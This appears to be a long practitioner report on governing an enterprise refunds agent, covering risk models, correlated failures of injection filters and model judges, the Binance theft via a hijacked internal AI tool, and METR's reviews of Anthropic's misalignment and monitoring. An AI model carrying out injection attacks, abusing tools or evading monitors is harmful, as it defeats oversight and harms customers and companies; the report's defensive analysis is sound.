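Because the formula multiplies by uncertainty, the measured risk is 0 whenever the system is completely certain, even if the system is wrong and the possible loss is enormous. Dixon recognises elsewhere in the paper that a confident agent with a wrong model can be very risky, and recommends checking separately whether stated probabilities match what happens. But the formula doesn't include the result of that check. This makes it a poor fit for a refunds agent, which could misread the returns policy and still be certain of its answer.

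Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, start from the path a failure takes through a system. In their banking example, a corrupted loan document leads to a wrong decision, a delayed review lets it through, and the mistake reaches an outside process. Their model, FRIESA-K, gives each path a score:

risk = (F × Rᵢ × E × S × A) / K

The numerator is the product of how often the threat occurs, how reachable the system is, how easy the weakness is to exploit, how severe the final harm is and how far it spreads. K is the probability of a catastrophe without controls divided by the probability with them. In the banking example, the controls cut that probability from about 30% to 22%, so K is 1.34.

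Following a path shows which controls are relevant. For example, a filter on incoming email does nothing about a wrong price in the order database. The researchers also weakened one control at a time and found that poor detection raised the banking agent's score most. A company could do the same to decide which control to improve first.

The scores are not amounts of money. The banking agent scored 966,412, but Karim and colleagues say such scores are suitable only for comparisons. They used default values for the inputs and simulated 0.75 seconds, so the 22% does not estimate how often a real bank's agent would fail.

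| | Net-value formula | Belief-at-Risk | FRIESA-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Average yearly gain or loss | Tail loss, adjusted for uncertain or changing beliefs | Relative risk of one failure path |
| How controls enter | Lower expected loss, higher oversight cost | Multiply by (1 − effectiveness) | Divide by K |
| Evidence | None yet | Daily prices of five US shares and an index fund, 2021–2025 | Simulations of a warehouse robot and a banking agent |
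| Use for the refunds agent | Comparing levels of review | Little, because a confident mistake scores zero | Finding the weakest control |

No one has shown that any of these models can predict an enterprise agent's losses. The net-value formula is the easiest to check, because the retailer can compare each term with its accounts after a few months.

### Estimating control effectiveness

Both published models depend on a figure for how well the controls work, which is hard to verify. One model uses the percentage of risk removed and the other uses K, so a control that removes 80% of the risk has a K of 5.

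Dixon suggests counting incidents before and after the company introduces a control. If a human approval step cuts unauthorised actions from 100 a year to 20, its effectiveness is 1 − 20/100, or 80%. Even with that many incidents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 88%, assuming the incidents are independent. The remaining share of risk could therefore be anywhere from 12% to 32%.

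Rare incidents give much weaker evidence. Suppose disclosures fall from four in one year to one in the next, which suggests the control is 75% effective. If the control did nothing and the five disclosures fell at random between the two years, there would still be a 19% chance of one or none in the second year. The number of cases, the model or the attackers may also have changed. A direct test avoids some of these problems because the retailer can run the same cases with the control on and off.

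Counting incidents also leaves out their size. A reviewer who catches eight of ten wrong refunds has an 80% catch rate, but if the two missed refunds were for $1,000 each and the other eight for $20 each, the reviewer prevented only 7% of the loss. For wrong refunds, the retailer should measure effectiveness as the share of the dollar loss prevented.

### Controls that fail together

Companies often combine several controls and multiply their failure rates to estimate the residual risk. Suppose an input filter stops 90% of injection attacks and a model judge that checks each refund also stops 90%. If their failures are independent, the share of attacks that gets past both is 10% × 10%, or 1%. If the judge misses every attack that the filter misses, it stops no additional attacks and the share stays at 10%.

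| How the judge performs on attacks the filter missed | Attacks that get through | Expected loss, if $1,000,000 without controls |
|---|---|---|
| Stops 90% | 1% | $10,000 |
| Stops 50% | 5% | $50,000 |
| Stops none | 10% | $100,000 |

The retailer could therefore underestimate its residual risk by a factor of ten even with correct figures for each control. Shared failures are likely if the filter and the judge use the same language model, since a message that gets past one may get past the other. Employees can have the same weakness if they see only the agent's account of a case. A limit in the payment system does not have this weakness.

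Karim and colleagues accept multiplication only as an approximation for controls that act on separate steps. They write that overlapping controls need a joint model, because otherwise a company will count the same protection twice. They leave the case of several agents with shared controls for future work.

The retailer can measure the overlap between the two controls' failures by sending attacks through the whole system, without a complicated model. Of 1,000 attempts, about ten would get through if the controls failed independently and about 100 if they always failed together. At $0.50 per attempt, the test costs $500. Testing each control separately would show that each stops 90% of attacks, but would not measure the overlap.

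### Evidence on the benefits

Estimates of business value need the same scrutiny as estimates of risk, because a company can easily mistake more activity for more value. The best evidence comes from software development, where companies have used AI tools for several years and keep detailed records.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of output. Output, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to a program), rose from an average of 21.2 a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

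Some of that rise may have had other causes. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and removed changes that affected the whole company in the same month. This gave a main estimate of 1.46 times the earlier output. They think the true effect lies between the two figures, because the lower estimate would also exclude the effect of AI improvements that reached everyone at once. The company was keen on AI and set no limit on spending, so other companies would probably see a smaller rise.

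Monthly spending on one AI coding tool also rose, from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. A company that based its estimate of running costs on the first month would have badly underestimated them. If the refunds agent's cost rose from $0.50 to $5 per case, the retailer would lose $900,000 of its yearly savings.

The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers had a fixed capacity for careful review and approved the extra pull requests with less attention.

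He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality, since the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. However, many defects do not lead to reversals, and the study did not measure how many errors reviewers caught. The study still gives reason to doubt that the retailer's reviewers would catch 75% of errors regardless of workload. If they caught only 50%, selective review would be worth $928,000, less than full autonomy. Overload would reduce the value of reviewing every case most, since that requires nearly seven times as many reviews as selective review.

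More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more finished products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier and compared what happened next.

| Measure | Increase with all types of AI coding tool |
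|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 180% |
| Projects a developer worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. When one stage speeds up and the next does not, work piles up between them. They also found more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The new apps may be worse, or users may need longer to find them.

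The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, which can be valuable without a public release. Refund cases also differ from commits, because a settled refund is close to what the customer wants. The retailer should expect a smaller gap between activity and value but still needs to check for one.

The $1.2 million labour saving is the least certain figure. If the agent saves each employee an hour a day but the retailer neither reduces paid hours nor gives staff other useful work, it will save no money. If only half the saved time has any value, full autonomy is worth $340,000 and reviewing every case is worth $60,000. A pilot should therefore measure paid hours and resolved complaints, as well as the number of cases the agent closes.

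### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft, as Radcliffe reported in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, and North Korea denied it. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) describes Binance's account of the attack. The figure in its title is in Singapore dollars.

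- **June.** An engineer on the team responsible for the exchange's wallets, which hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the team.
- **September.** Another engineer went through a fake recruitment process and downloaded malicious code.
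- **20 October.** The hackers used that engineer's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems.
- **29 October.** They ran a malicious script and emptied five wallets of one currency in four minutes. Transfers continued for nearly four hours.

The hijacked AI tool was one of several steps in the Binance hack. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fake recruiters held several rounds of interviews, including a video call with a supposed chief executive. The security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the hijacked tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

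The relevant figure is therefore how much the tool increased the chance of the theft, so a company shouldn't enter the full $6.3 billion in its risk register as the cost of an AI failure. If, for illustration, the yearly chance was 1 in 1,000 without the tool and 2 in 1,000 with it, the tool would add $6.3 million a year to the expected loss. Nobody could tell those two probabilities apart using Binance's records, yet the added expected loss could exceed everything the tool saved.

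The theft also shows why a count of blocked attacks is a poor guide to extreme losses. Binance reported stopping 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If the theft was the only attack that succeeded, Binance's controls stopped 98% of the attacks, but the one they missed may be the largest financial theft ever.

Binance's emergency measures did not reliably limit the loss either. Suspending withdrawals did not stop all the transfers, and staff had to devise new procedures for cancelling permissions while the theft continued. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted. A severity estimate that assumed an immediate shutdown would have been far too low.

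### The dispute over pricing extreme losses

One view is that a company has to put a price on extreme losses because every decision implies one anyway. If the retailer declines to spend $100,000 on a control that would prevent a $50 million loss, it has in effect judged the yearly chance of that loss to be below 1 in 500. Writing the number down lets others challenge it. Insurers also price rare losses, although they can spread them over many customers. Dixon argues that many organisations still have no way to turn broad categories of AI risk into a measure of residual risk.

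The opposing view is that a business should not rely on an average when one loss can end it. Suppose the retailer is worth $50 million and an agent has a 1% chance each year of bankrupting it. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, less than the $952,000 the agent saves, so deployment has a positive net value. But over ten years, the retailer would have a 9.6% chance of going bankrupt, and it could not then recover the loss through later savings.

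*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) draws on this second tradition, citing work on risk management that puts avoiding ruin ahead of increasing the average gain. It applies the idea to a much smaller problem, an agent that spends its whole budget and produces nothing. Once spending becomes significant and the agent has saved no work, the paper's software allows only actions that lead to a draft, a file or another usable result. This limits the cost without requiring an estimate of the probability of failure.

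No company can avoid every chance of ruin. A retailer also risks bankruptcy from a warehouse fire or a bad loan, and it needs at least a rough probability of each to decide which risks are small enough to accept. Limits can fail too, as they did at Binance. In tests, Tripathi and colleagues' software intervened in 94.8% of events that broke a policy, missing about one in 20. It also completed only 86.9% of tasks. If the retailer had to return the other 13.1% of its cases to staff, handling them would cost $157,200 a year.

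The disagreement matters less when a company can limit the loss cheaply. Suppose the refunds agent normally pays $30,000 a day. The payment system could stop the agent's refunds when they reach $60,000 in a day and alert a manager. An attacker with thousands of stolen cards could get around the $500 limit per card, but not the daily limit. If nobody responded over a three-day weekend, the loss would be at most $180,000, which the retailer could survive whether the chance of an attack was 1% or one in a million.

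The daily limit would sometimes stop the agent during busy periods, such as the weeks after Christmas. If staff had to handle 5,000 extra cases as a result, the retailer would lose $27,500 in savings. The retailer can estimate that loss from last year's refunds far more easily than it can estimate the chance of an attack that has never happened.

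## Who approves deployment and who bears the remaining risk

The retailer now has test results, an estimate of the agent's net value and a list of losses that its controls will not prevent. Someone has to accept those losses on the company's behalf. El Filali and Bedar argue that engineers should not be solely responsible for this process, because the tests determine how much risk the company takes and when the agent may act without approval.

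Many companies haven't settled who owns AI governance. In an early 2026 survey reported in VentureBeat's *The Agentic Reckoning* (2026), 43% of respondents said a central team owned it at their company, and 23% said their company had not agreed on an owner.

### Five roles and their incentives

In a large company, five groups usually take part in the decision. Each has some reason to read the test results favourably.

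| Role | Part in the decision | Reason to read the results favourably |
|---|---|---|
| Business owner, here the head of customer service | Proposes the agent and answers for its performance | The labour savings improve the department's budget |
| Development team | Builds the agent and supplies evidence | A refusal could waste months of work |
| Independent risk function | Checks the evidence and can block the launch | It relies on other departments for information and doesn't want to seem obstructive |
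| Internal audit | Checks whether everyone followed the procedure | Auditors who helped design the procedure would be criticising their own work |
| Board | Sets the company's overall limits on risk | Directors may have promised investors savings from AI |

The risk function can also be too strict, because its staff may be blamed for a harmful launch but not for missed savings. They could keep asking for more tests while other employees continue to handle every refund at $6 a case. Requirements agreed before testing make it harder to delay approval this way, because the risk function has to point to one that the agent failed.

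Each owner named in the risk register should sign to accept the risk from their own hazard. The head of customer service shouldn't accept every risk just because the agent is used in that department. If a result exceeds an owner's tolerance, someone more senior should decide whether to allow an exception.

A small company without a risk function or internal audit can still require a second signature from someone who gains nothing from the launch.

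### What an outside reviewer adds

All five groups work for the company or oversee it, so the company may also want an outsider's opinion. Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models show what an outsider can add. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one reader's commentary on the 186-page second report, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

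The research group METR reviewed that rating in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

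The reviewers reached the same rating for a different reason, and the reason affects how long the rating will hold. A more capable model could remove the main source of safety even if Anthropic kept every safeguard. The retailer could make a similar mistake if its pilot suffered few injection attacks. That result might continue after launch if the controls had stopped the attacks, but probably not if fraudsters hadn't noticed the agent yet.

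Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have concluded. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

Anthropic has since given METR more access. Six METR staff received nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk team, along with company hardware and office space, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

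METR used this kind of access to examine the risk that AI could automate Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Readers can't check much of the basis for that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its conclusions. A company that hires a reviewer should agree to at least that much disclosure.

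Outside reviewers can also be too close to the company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

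METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public, which is some evidence of its independence. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and later updated its review to reflect Anthropic's planned changes. But METR can't stop Anthropic from releasing a model. The retailer's risk function can block a launch, although its staff depend on the retailer for their jobs.

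The retailer could have an outside reviewer read a few hundred traces, try to get around the restrictions on orders and email, and judge whether the evidence supports the stated reason for approval. The reviewer doesn't need to repeat every test. The reviewer should report directly to the board and be paid a fee that doesn't depend on the verdict.

### The approval record

An approval record sets out what the company allowed the agent to do, on what evidence and for how long. El Filali and Bedar want the test suites, thresholds and grading rules kept as evidence too. They write that without these records, accountability becomes "informal judgment and retrospective justification".

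The record for the refunds agent might look like this. It uses the pilot in which the agent got 2% of refunds wrong, and the injection result is invented.

| Entry | Refunds agent |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Refund requests from customers with an account, excluding gift returns |
| Autonomy level | Staff approve about 58,000 refunds a year, including the riskiest 15% of cases, and the agent settles the rest alone |
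| Version | The exact model, instructions, tools and permissions that the testers used |
| Requirements passed | The restrictions on orders, email and payments held in every direct test, and 14 of 2,000 injection attempts succeeded (0.7%, against a limit of 1%) |
| Requirements failed | The agent got 2% of refunds wrong, against a limit of 1% |
| Uncertainty | The true error rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 2.4%, and 2,000 clean runs cannot rule out 300 disclosures a year |
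| Residual risk | Wrong refunds costing $80,000 a year and two disclosures costing $50,000 |
| Reason for accepting it | Staff catch the most expensive errors, and software outside the model restricts access to customer data |
| Accepting officers | The finance director, the privacy director and the head of fraud prevention |
| Plan for stopping | The manager on duty can disable the refund tool, and staff take over the queue |
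| Expiry | Six months after launch, or earlier if the agent changes |

The agent could still launch despite the failed requirement, because the two-limit scheme allows conditional approval for an error rate of up to 2%. But this agent is at that limit, and its true error rate could be higher. At 2.4%, wrong refunds would cost $96,000 a year even with the planned reviews.

Bringing that down to the agreed $80,000 could take about 47,000 more reviews, which would cost $94,000 and prevent only $16,000 in losses. The finance director may reasonably prefer to accept the extra $16,000. But that would mean raising the tolerance after seeing the results, which the retailer had tried to prevent by setting it in advance. The record should therefore show the higher figure as an exception, with its own expiry date and the chief executive's signature.

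The agent's permissions should also match its permitted use. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends controls that prevent an agent approved for low-risk tasks from taking on riskier ones by itself. It also suggests starting with limited access and autonomy, and expanding or reducing them as test results come in. The retailer could begin with refunds below $50 and sign a new record before raising the limit.

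McKinsey's *Deploying agentic AI with safety and security* recommends a contingency plan for every critical agent, including a way to shut the agent down and something to replace it. It also advises companies to keep a central list of all their agents, including pilots and those still in development. Without this list, a department could call its agent a pilot, connect it to real customers and never ask for approval.

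### Four ways to respond to a risk

Risk managers generally choose to avoid a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or accept it. The retailer can make a different choice for each hazard.

| Response | What the retailer does | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Staff handle gift returns, so the agent never searches other people's orders | $55,000 in lost savings |
| Reduce | Staff review 58,000 refunds, and software restricts orders, email and payments | $116,000 for the reviews, plus maintenance of the software |
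| Transfer | An insurer or the agent's supplier pays part of a large loss | A premium or a higher price |
| Accept | The retailer pays for the remaining wrong refunds and disclosures | $130,000 in expected losses |

The retailer could avoid all of these risks by not deploying the agent, but it would give up the savings and keep the errors its staff already make. If it accepts the remaining losses, it should budget for the $130,000. A manager who has to cover that money from the department's own budget is likely to read the next set of results more carefully.

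Some of the remaining risk falls on people who never agreed to it. The $25,000 cost of a disclosure is the retailer's, and may not reflect the harm to a customer whose address reaches an abusive former partner. A customer wrongly denied a refund loses money that the retailer keeps. The retailer should therefore give customers an easy way to have a person review the agent's decision, and count the decisions that staff overturn.

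### Who is liable for what an agent does

An AI agent has no legal personality, so a court can't make it pay compensation. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, but a retailer whose agent promises a refund that its policy excludes can expect a similar argument from the customer.

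Product liability may also apply. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and a company that substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer. The directive deals with injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, so it would rarely apply to a wrong refund.

The retailer may recover some losses from its supplier, depending on the contract. Suppose the supplier receives the full $100,000 a year in running costs and limits its liability to one year's fees. If a fault in its software disclosed the data of 30 customers, the retailer would lose $750,000 and recover at most $100,000. The retailer would also have to prove that the software caused the disclosure, which could be impossible without traces.

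A buyer should therefore negotiate access to evidence as well as compensation. The contract could require the supplier to provide exportable traces, give notice before any model change, report security incidents promptly and allow adversarial testing. Suppliers may resist some of this. In VentureBeat's early 2026 survey, 31% of respondents named suppliers' lack of openness as their biggest obstacle to governing AI.

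### What insurance covers

An article in American Banker warns that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps in cover for AI. It cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. But few companies used generative AI in 2021, and the number of lawsuits doesn't show how much insurers would have to pay.

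Some insurers now exclude AI-related claims. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover. Specialist policies are also available, including one that the Canadian company Armilla launched with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. It can pay when an AI system performs worse than it did at the start. To make such a claim, a company needs reliable test results that show how well the system originally worked. Specialist insurers also tend to ask for records of testing and human oversight before they offer cover.

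Insurance is most useful for losses that are rare and large. Suppose a policy covers up to $1 million a year after the retailer has paid the first $100,000. Two separate disclosures would together cost $50,000, so the insurer would pay nothing. If one fault exposed 30 customers and cost $750,000, the insurer would pay $650,000.

The retailer should also ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers losses from prompt injection. Theft cover may not apply if the company's own authorised software sent the money, even if an attacker manipulated it.

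### Binding rules and voluntary guidance in December 2026

The EU's AI Act is binding, but the EU has postponed the duties most relevant to companies that deploy agents. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

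From then on, the European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) will require deployers to use a high-risk system according to its instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A junior employee who lacks the authority to stop the system would not qualify. Refunds are not among the Act's high-risk uses, so these duties probably don't apply to the retailer's agent.

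Systems already in use when the high-risk rules begin are generally exempt until someone makes significant changes to their design. A company that often updates its agent shouldn't rely on this exemption, because a new model or an additional tool might count as such a change.

Other parts of the Act already apply, including the transparency duties in Article 50, which took effect on 2 August 2026 according to the law firm COBALT. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that the postponement does not cover providers of systems that interact directly with people. These providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The retailer may count as a provider if it builds the agent itself. The Act also requires companies to support AI literacy among their staff, although the European Union softened this duty in July.

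On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance that had shaped how US banks test and approve their statistical models. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC, which supervises national banks and issued the guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve, says generative and agentic AI are "not within the scope" because they are new and changing quickly.

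A bank therefore can't use the new guidance as a rulebook for agents. Even for the models the guidance does cover, the regulators write that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", as quoted in *SR 11-7 Is Dead* (2026). The regulators plan to ask for comments on AI separately, according to *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. Until they publish something more specific, banks that use agents still have to follow general laws on lending, consumer protection and data security.

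The framework for agentic AI from Singapore's IMDA is voluntary. It asks companies to assign people responsibility for what agents do, but following it does not remove a company's liability under ordinary law.

| Rule or guidance | Status in December 2026 | Effect on the refunds agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, transparency and AI literacy | Binding now | Customers must know they are dealing with AI, and staff need training |
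| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably none |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Binding now | Protects customer data and restricts some fully automated decisions |
| US bank guidance on model risk | Not binding, and excludes agents | None |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary | Useful for assigning responsibilities |
| Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners | Voluntary | Advises against using agents for sensitive tasks |
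| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Useful for documenting tests |

The EU rows apply only if the retailer serves customers in the EU. Voluntary guidance can become binding if a company promises in a contract to follow it. A court or insurer might also use it to judge whether the company took reasonable care. If the retailer goes against the agencies' advice and lets its agent handle money and personal data, the approval record should explain why.

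### What surveys show about current practice

Companies have recently reported less willingness to rely on automated tests alone. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, describes two surveys in which VentureBeat asked companies whether they already allowed certain changes to live systems based on automated evaluation results, without human review, or were preparing to within a year. Among companies that deploy autonomous agents, the share answering yes fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August.

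In August, 32% of surveyed companies that deploy autonomous agents already allowed changes without human review for specific low-risk agents or types of change, and 24% were building towards it. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July. Of all 140 respondents, including those whose companies don't deploy autonomous agents, 47% said their companies allowed unreviewed changes or planned to.

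The samples are only partly comparable. People with the final say on buying AI made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. That difference doesn't explain the fall. These buyers were more willing than average to allow unreviewed changes in both months, so having more of them should have raised the August figure. The share of these buyers willing to allow such changes also fell, from 88% in July to 61% in August.

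But each survey drew on a separate group of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between the two surveys. Large companies rarely adopt software that quickly, which suggests that a different set of companies answered in August. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* reports that the share allowing or planning unreviewed changes was 66% in an earlier survey in the series. The changes from 66% to 75% to 56% seem more likely to reflect differences between the samples than a steady trend.

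Wording can change the result even more. Millares (2026) reports in *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds* that 98% of business leaders surveyed by the cloud services company Caylent would let agents change live systems. But the question added "provided the right safeguards are in place", and few people would object to an agent with the right safeguards. Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) asked leaders for a forecast instead, and 61% said they expect most of the agents in use within four years to be generally autonomous, with people overseeing them.

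The surveys also suggest that many companies have had approved agents fail. In August, 61% of respondents whose companies test before deployment told VentureBeat that at least one agent or other language-model feature had passed internal tests and then caused a failure that affected customers within the past year, as Plumb reports. The figure doesn't show what share of agents failed, since a company with 50 agents counts even if only one of them did.

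Seeing a tested agent fail a customer didn't necessarily make companies more cautious. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that companies in its July survey that had approved an agent based on a misleading evaluation were the most likely to remove human review. The rise in trust that month came mainly from companies that had not yet had such a failure.

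## Monitoring deployed agents and approving changes

The approval record covers one version of the agent, which the retailer tested on cases resembling last year's. Customers, attackers and suppliers will behave differently over time. The retailer should therefore widen the agent's authority gradually, check its live results, and decide again whether to approve the agent whenever someone wants to change it.

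### Releasing the agent in stages

In shadow running, the agent works on the same live cases as the staff but can't act on them. Its refund and email tools only record what it would have done, and an employee settles each case as usual. The pilot behind the approval record could have worked this way. Suppose the agent and the staff disagree on 150 of 5,000 cases, and a second employee finds that the agent was wrong in 100 of them and the staff in 50. In this example, running the agent costs $2,500 and the second employee's reviews cost $900.

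The retailer learns that the agent gets about 2% of refunds wrong and employees get about 1% wrong. It had assumed an employee error rate of zero in its net-value estimate. Both measured rates could be slightly low, because nobody rechecks cases where the agent and the employee made the same mistake.

Shadow running can't show how customers would respond to the agent. If the agent would have asked for a photograph and the employee didn't, the two conversations can't be compared after that point. In the next stage, the agent therefore handles a small share of live cases. The retailer should choose these cases at random so that it can compare complaints fairly between the agent and the staff.

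| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to advance | Trigger for restriction or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Propose refunds and draft emails | At most 2% of 5,000 proposals are wrong | None needed, because the agent cannot act |
| 5% of cases | Handle cases while staff approve every refund and email | In 2,000 cases, reviewers catch at least 75% of wrong refunds and customers complain no more than usual | Any disclosure, or twice the usual rate of complaints |
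| Small refunds | Settle refunds below $50 alone | Three months with losses on course to stay within the finance director's tolerance | Nine wrong refunds in a weekly sample of 200 |
| Full approved authority | Settle everything except the refunds that staff must approve | A new approval record before any further increase | The same weekly trigger, and an automatic stop at $60,000 in a day |

At a 5% share, the retailer needs about ten weeks to collect 2,000 cases. Raising the share to 20% would cut that to less than three weeks, but an undiscovered fault would affect four times as many customers each day.

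The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends setting rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and storing versions that operators can restore. Restrictions can be automatic because a false alarm only wastes staff time, but a person should sign off before an agent's permissions are expanded.

Switching back to human staff also requires enough people to handle the full workload, about 3,850 cases a week. A retailer that has dismissed its refunds team can't switch the agent off for long. It could permanently leave a random 2% of cases with employees, giving up $22,000 a year in savings. These employees could not handle the full workload, but they could train temporary workers, and their cases would remain a comparison group for the agent.

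### Leading signals and realised losses

Losses are often discovered late. A customer who receives two refunds may never mention it, and the retailer might learn of a disclosure only when the victim writes in. Leading signals are changes that can appear before any loss.

| Signal | What it could mean | First check |
|---|---|---|
| More blocked requests for other customers' orders | A faulty update, or an attacker looking for a way in | Read every blocked run from that day |
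| More cases passed to staff | Harder cases or a broken tool | Compare the case mix and tool errors with last month's |
| Fewer cases passed to staff | The agent now settles cases it used to escalate | Review a sample of those cases |
| Longer runs and higher costs | The agent keeps retrying a failing tool | Look for errors and duplicate payments |
| A different mix of cases | The old error rate no longer applies | Recalculate the rate for the new mix |

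A change in the mix of cases can raise losses even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the agent gets 1% of ordinary refunds wrong but 11% of those involving a voucher. If 10% of refunds involve a voucher, the overall error rate is 2%. When a promotion raises that share to 30%, the rate rises to 4%.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises operators to prioritize cases in which a safeguard blocked an action or a human reviewer refused one. For the refunds agent, a blocked request for someone else's order does no harm, but it shows that only one restriction prevented a possible disclosure. The agencies also recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs, and denying agents write access to those logs.

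Pan and colleagues suggest stronger responses to more severe problems, ranging from extra logging, through a pause, a request for human confirmation and a block, to complete isolation. The retailer might read more traces when costs rise by a fifth, but disable the email tool immediately after one disclosure. It can judge its monitoring by how many serious actions it missed, how many false alarms staff handled, and how long each problem took to notice and contain.

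### Sampling live cases for human review

The riskiest refunds, which staff approve, are not representative of the requests the agent settles alone. To estimate the agent's error rate on those requests, staff need to review a random sample of them. The sample needs to include refusals, because a wrongly refused refund leaves no unusual payment to investigate.

Checking 200 cases a week at $6 each costs about $62,000 a year. If the agent's usual error rate is 2%, an alarm set at nine errors a week would sound by chance about once a year. If the rate rose to 5%, the alarm would sound in two weeks out of three. If it rose to only 3%, the alarm would sound in just 15% of weeks, so the retailer should also add up the results over each quarter.

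Reviewers should work out the correct refund before they see what the agent paid, or they may just accept its explanation. They can also read cases that a monitor has flagged, but must count them separately. If they find four errors in the 200 random cases and 15 in another 50 flagged ones, the estimated error rate is 2%. Combining the two groups would wrongly raise the estimate to 7.6%.

### How a change can void earlier evidence

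Pan and colleagues write that a reliability claim needs results for the exact configuration in use. When a company changes the model, instructions, tools or workflow, it should document the change and retest whatever the change could affect.

| Change | Evidence that may no longer hold | Evidence that probably survives |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Error rates, injection results and the judge's measured accuracy | Direct tests of limits in the order, email and payment systems |
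| New instructions | Behaviour in cases the new wording affects, and perhaps in others | The same direct tests |
| New tool | The list of hazards, because the agent can combine tools | Tests of existing limits, if the new tool cannot get around them |
| Wider permission | Loss estimates that relied on the old limit | Error rates for cases within the old limit |
| New returns policy | The correct results in the scenario library | Direct tests of access restrictions |

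*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether logged runs could be reproduced after a system change. Given the same recorded inputs and random seeds, the old model reproduced all 99 runs, but only two after a change to the low-level software running it. A larger model reproduced none. The company therefore needs new evidence after either change, although these results don't show that either was harmful, because a different run isn't necessarily a worse one.

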